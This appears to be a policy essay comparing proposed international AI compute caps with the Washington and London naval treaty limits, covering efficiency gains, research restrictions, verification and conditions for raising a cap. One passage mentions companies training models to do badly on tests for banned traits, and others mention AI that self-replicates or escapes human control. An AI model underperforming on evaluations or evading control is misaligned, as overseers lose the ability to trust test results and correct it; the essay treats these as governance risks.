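Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the amount needed falls sixfold a year. If a cap of 10^24 operations took effect today and that rate continued, a training run at the cap in three years would achieve what takes 2.2 × 10^26 operations today. That is more than twice California's threshold of 10^26, which, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

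| Time since the cap took effect | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^26 |

The threefold rate is an older estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Ho and colleagues get the ninefold rate by tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

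All these rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, because they could measure the effect of compute in only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implied fourfold gains and another twentyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale. A cap might slow the gains, since developers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, or it might speed them up by moving researchers from scaling to efficiency. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a model trained at the cap after three years would match one trained with 27 times as much compute when the cap began.

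The lower thresholds would weaken just as fast. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow a run of 10^22 operations without approval. With sixfold gains a year, such a run would in three years be as good as a run of 2.2 × 10^24 today, which the draft would ban. Even with threefold gains a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unregistered chips from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to keep the same assurance. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

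### Restricting research

Miotti proposes lowering the threshold over time. Governments would meet at least once a year to review it, because better algorithms would make dangerous AI possible with less compute. To cancel out sixfold gains each year, they would have to reduce a limit of 10^24 to about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years. A falling limit would give developers a reason to train at the old limit just before each reduction. Each reduction would also make more existing models illegal, and some of these might already have spread.

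Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop the gains. Their draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised uses would stay legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them.

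The Washington Treaty left engineers free to improve a cruiser within its weight limit. If the research restrictions worked, an AI cap would be very different from the cruiser limit, because much of the competition below the cap would also be illegal.

A single discovery could still undo years of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Researchers can also work on algorithms with far less equipment than training a leading model requires.

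The use of AI in AI research is now a bigger problem for the research ban. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI research. In November 2026, according to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If so, a ban would have to cover what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. The draft predicted that such controls would be more invasive.

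### When reaching the cap would do no harm

A cruiser limit and an AI cap have different purposes. The Washington powers wanted to spend less on competing with one another, so the result was disappointing when they all built expensive ships at the limit. An AI cap is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level. MIRI says the main goal of its threshold is to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. If every model up to the cap is safe, the treaty would not have failed even if a hundred developers reached it.

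A common limit would also help developers who already want to slow down. Finke describes companies that want, or claim to want, to go more slowly and spend more on safety, but expect rivals to overtake them if they do. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted an international agreement was feasible. Under a cap, such companies could stop at the limit without worrying that a competitor would legally go further. The 1922 limit similarly protected Britain from the escalation that Frederic Dreyer had feared.

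Both arguments depend on putting the cap in the right place, and MIRI admits that "nobody knows" how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that could do research on its own. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, so it puts the cap well below today's best models, which people have used without the disaster it fears. Nobody at Washington justified the figure of 10,000 tons either, but a poor choice there mainly cost money, while an AI cap set too high could allow the model it was supposed to prevent.

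A cap that is fairly safe when one developer reaches it might not be safe when many do. Suppose each developer at the cap has an independent 1% chance a year of an accident or theft that causes serious harm. With fifty developers, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 40%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of developers at the cap matters as well as its level.

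Developers could also cross a capability cap by accident. As MIRI points out, they learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late. Japan likewise learned how overweight its *Myōkō*-class cruisers were only when the first one ran trials. If several companies each aimed for the strongest AI just below human level, some would probably overshoot.

A ban on precursor traits would leave more of a margin. But Reason argues that today's leading models already have some of these traits, and the bill's sponsors describe current AI as able to automate research. If so, companies would have to make their models less capable, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Companies might then treat the test for banned traits as the target, keeping as much ability as they could without being caught by it. A company could pass by training its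 model to do badly on the test's questions.

### How quickly a developer could pass the cap

A navy that wanted to replace a treaty cruiser with a 15,000-ton ship needed years to design and build it, and rivals would probably have noticed. An AI developer at a compute cap could exceed the cap much faster if it still had the chips. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 12 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. The same chips could legally run existing models for the rest of the year.

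The closest naval parallel is *Mogami*, which Japan turned from a light cruiser into a heavy one by changing its guns. That conversion required a dockyard, whereas a data centre could switch from permitted to forbidden work with new software.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor how companies use chips as well as where they keep them. Inspectors could limit the connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips, which a country might need a decade or more to replace, but chose monitoring so that people could keep using existing AI.

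Inspectors also have to catch a violation during the training run. Daley points out that if they find a forbidden model only after someone has copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. British dockyard staff discovered *Gorizia*'s excess weight years after Italy finished the ship, but the British government could safely ignore it.

### Raising the cap

Finke asks when governments should relax a compute limit, which most proposals have left for later. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, while some weaker AI powers stay out, and recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more compute. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.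 A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, whereas the Washington Treaty required two years' notice.

Finke chose four months so that signatories could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly bought enough chips. The London Treaty of 1930 had a similar escape clause. Such a clause makes signing safer, but it also means a single country outside the agreement could end the limit.

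A limit that governments raised in steps would give developers a series of targets. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, each tenfold increase would add 0.39 points of capability, so a developer that stayed at the old limit would soon fall behind. A fixed end date would also let companies plan a burst of training for the day after. Finke mentions this risk and doubts that an expiry date alone would reflect whether AI had become safe.

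Companies might also treat the conditions for raising the cap as a target. Finke expects those with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions, regardless of what the conditions are meant to achieve. For example, if governments agreed to raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, companies might avoid reporting incidents, and someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause one deliberately. A condition based on progress in safety would be harder to game, but experts would also find it harder to agree that it had been met.

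Finke suggests that a limit on capability might make such conditions unnecessary. It could ban AI that copies itself without help, does a large share of today's mental work or carries out cyberattacks above a certain level. If the list described the dangers accurately, better algorithms would not make it out of date. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that a determined company could not get around.

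### Is there a tonnage for AI?

*AI Dialogue with China*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, cites the naval treaties to argue against any binding AI agreement. It says that countries that kept to the limits had reorganised their navies around them by the time Japan left the treaties, which gave Japan an advantage. It also claims that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" for AI, so a country could break an agreement without anyone noticing.

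The history is less clear than R Street suggests. It says Japan began unrestricted construction when it withdrew in 1934, but the limits applied until the end of 1936. The United States was still below its allowance then, so any shortage of ships was due more to Congress than to the treaty. R Street is right that limits can shape a navy's plans after they end, as the 1936 cruiser limit did in Britain.

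R Street supports the point about tonnage by noting that a model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training, are a poor guide to what it can do. This is a fair objection to a limit on parameters, but the main drafts would limit compute. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and months of planning. Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. MIRI adds that inspectors can check the total compute used by monitoring the chips.

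Compute is a better measure than tonnage in one respect, because the AI drafts include registers and inspectors from the start, whereas navies had to take a foreign cruiser's declared weight largely on trust. But the fighting power of a ton of cruiser changed much more slowly than the AI capability that an operation can produce. The best cruisers of 1931 were clearly superior to those of 1925 at the same 10,000 tons, yet nobody would have equated one with 60,000 tons of the older ships. If AI efficiency improves sixfold a year, a given amount of compute would achieve after one year what had previously taken six times as much. Daley accepts that compute is not a permanent stand-in for capability.

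Inspecting a training run could also expose a country's secrets. Daley explains that inspectors might need to know how many chips the country has, how they are connected and what they are doing, which could reveal its military projects or how quickly it could expand its computing power. A government that fears spying will limit access, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying, and its rivals will then ask for more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring systems that reveal only whether a run was legal, and testing how much else they leak.

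Daley also describes a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could make them as large as they liked. This would warn each side of the other's large runs without setting a maximum to build up to. It would suit two countries that expect any lead to be temporary, but a country that expected a lead to last would have good reason to keep its largest run secret.

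### Where the comparison with cruisers breaks down

A navy had to pay for every cruiser, but a developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it almost for free, so one model successfully trained up to the cap could reach thousands of people. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the file that contains everything it has learned, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models and would try only to stop people from training them much further. Because models are so easy to copy, a limit on their number would restrain developers very little, whereas a limit on cruisers forced navies to choose between large ships and many ships. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips, since each running copy needs some.

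Governments ordered the cruisers, while private companies develop most leading AI models. A navy that was behind could only ask parliament for money, but a company with a better model can pay for the next one from its sales. Companies also compete within each country. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another, or only four months of progress. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to restrain companies that take no part in the negotiations, and each government would have to police its own. Strict enforcement could remove competition above the cap more reliably than any naval treaty did.

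AI also changes much faster than ships did. Navies expected to keep a cruiser for 15 or 20 years and took eight years after the Washington Treaty to add a limit on numbers. Sixfold yearly gains over eight years would multiply the value of each operation by more than a million. Even Miotti's yearly reviews might be too slow. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval.

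The greatest difference between cruisers and AI is that an AI might endanger the people who build it. An overweight cruiser threatened other navies, and an admiral who could get away with building one had little reason not to. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would still want the best AI below the cap, but would be afraid to exceed it. Fear of a rival would then be a reason to insist on inspections rather than to cheat. The naval record offers no evidence of how governments behave in that situation, and many governments do not yet believe superintelligence is that dangerous. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence might see the cap as the only obstacle to a permanent lead.
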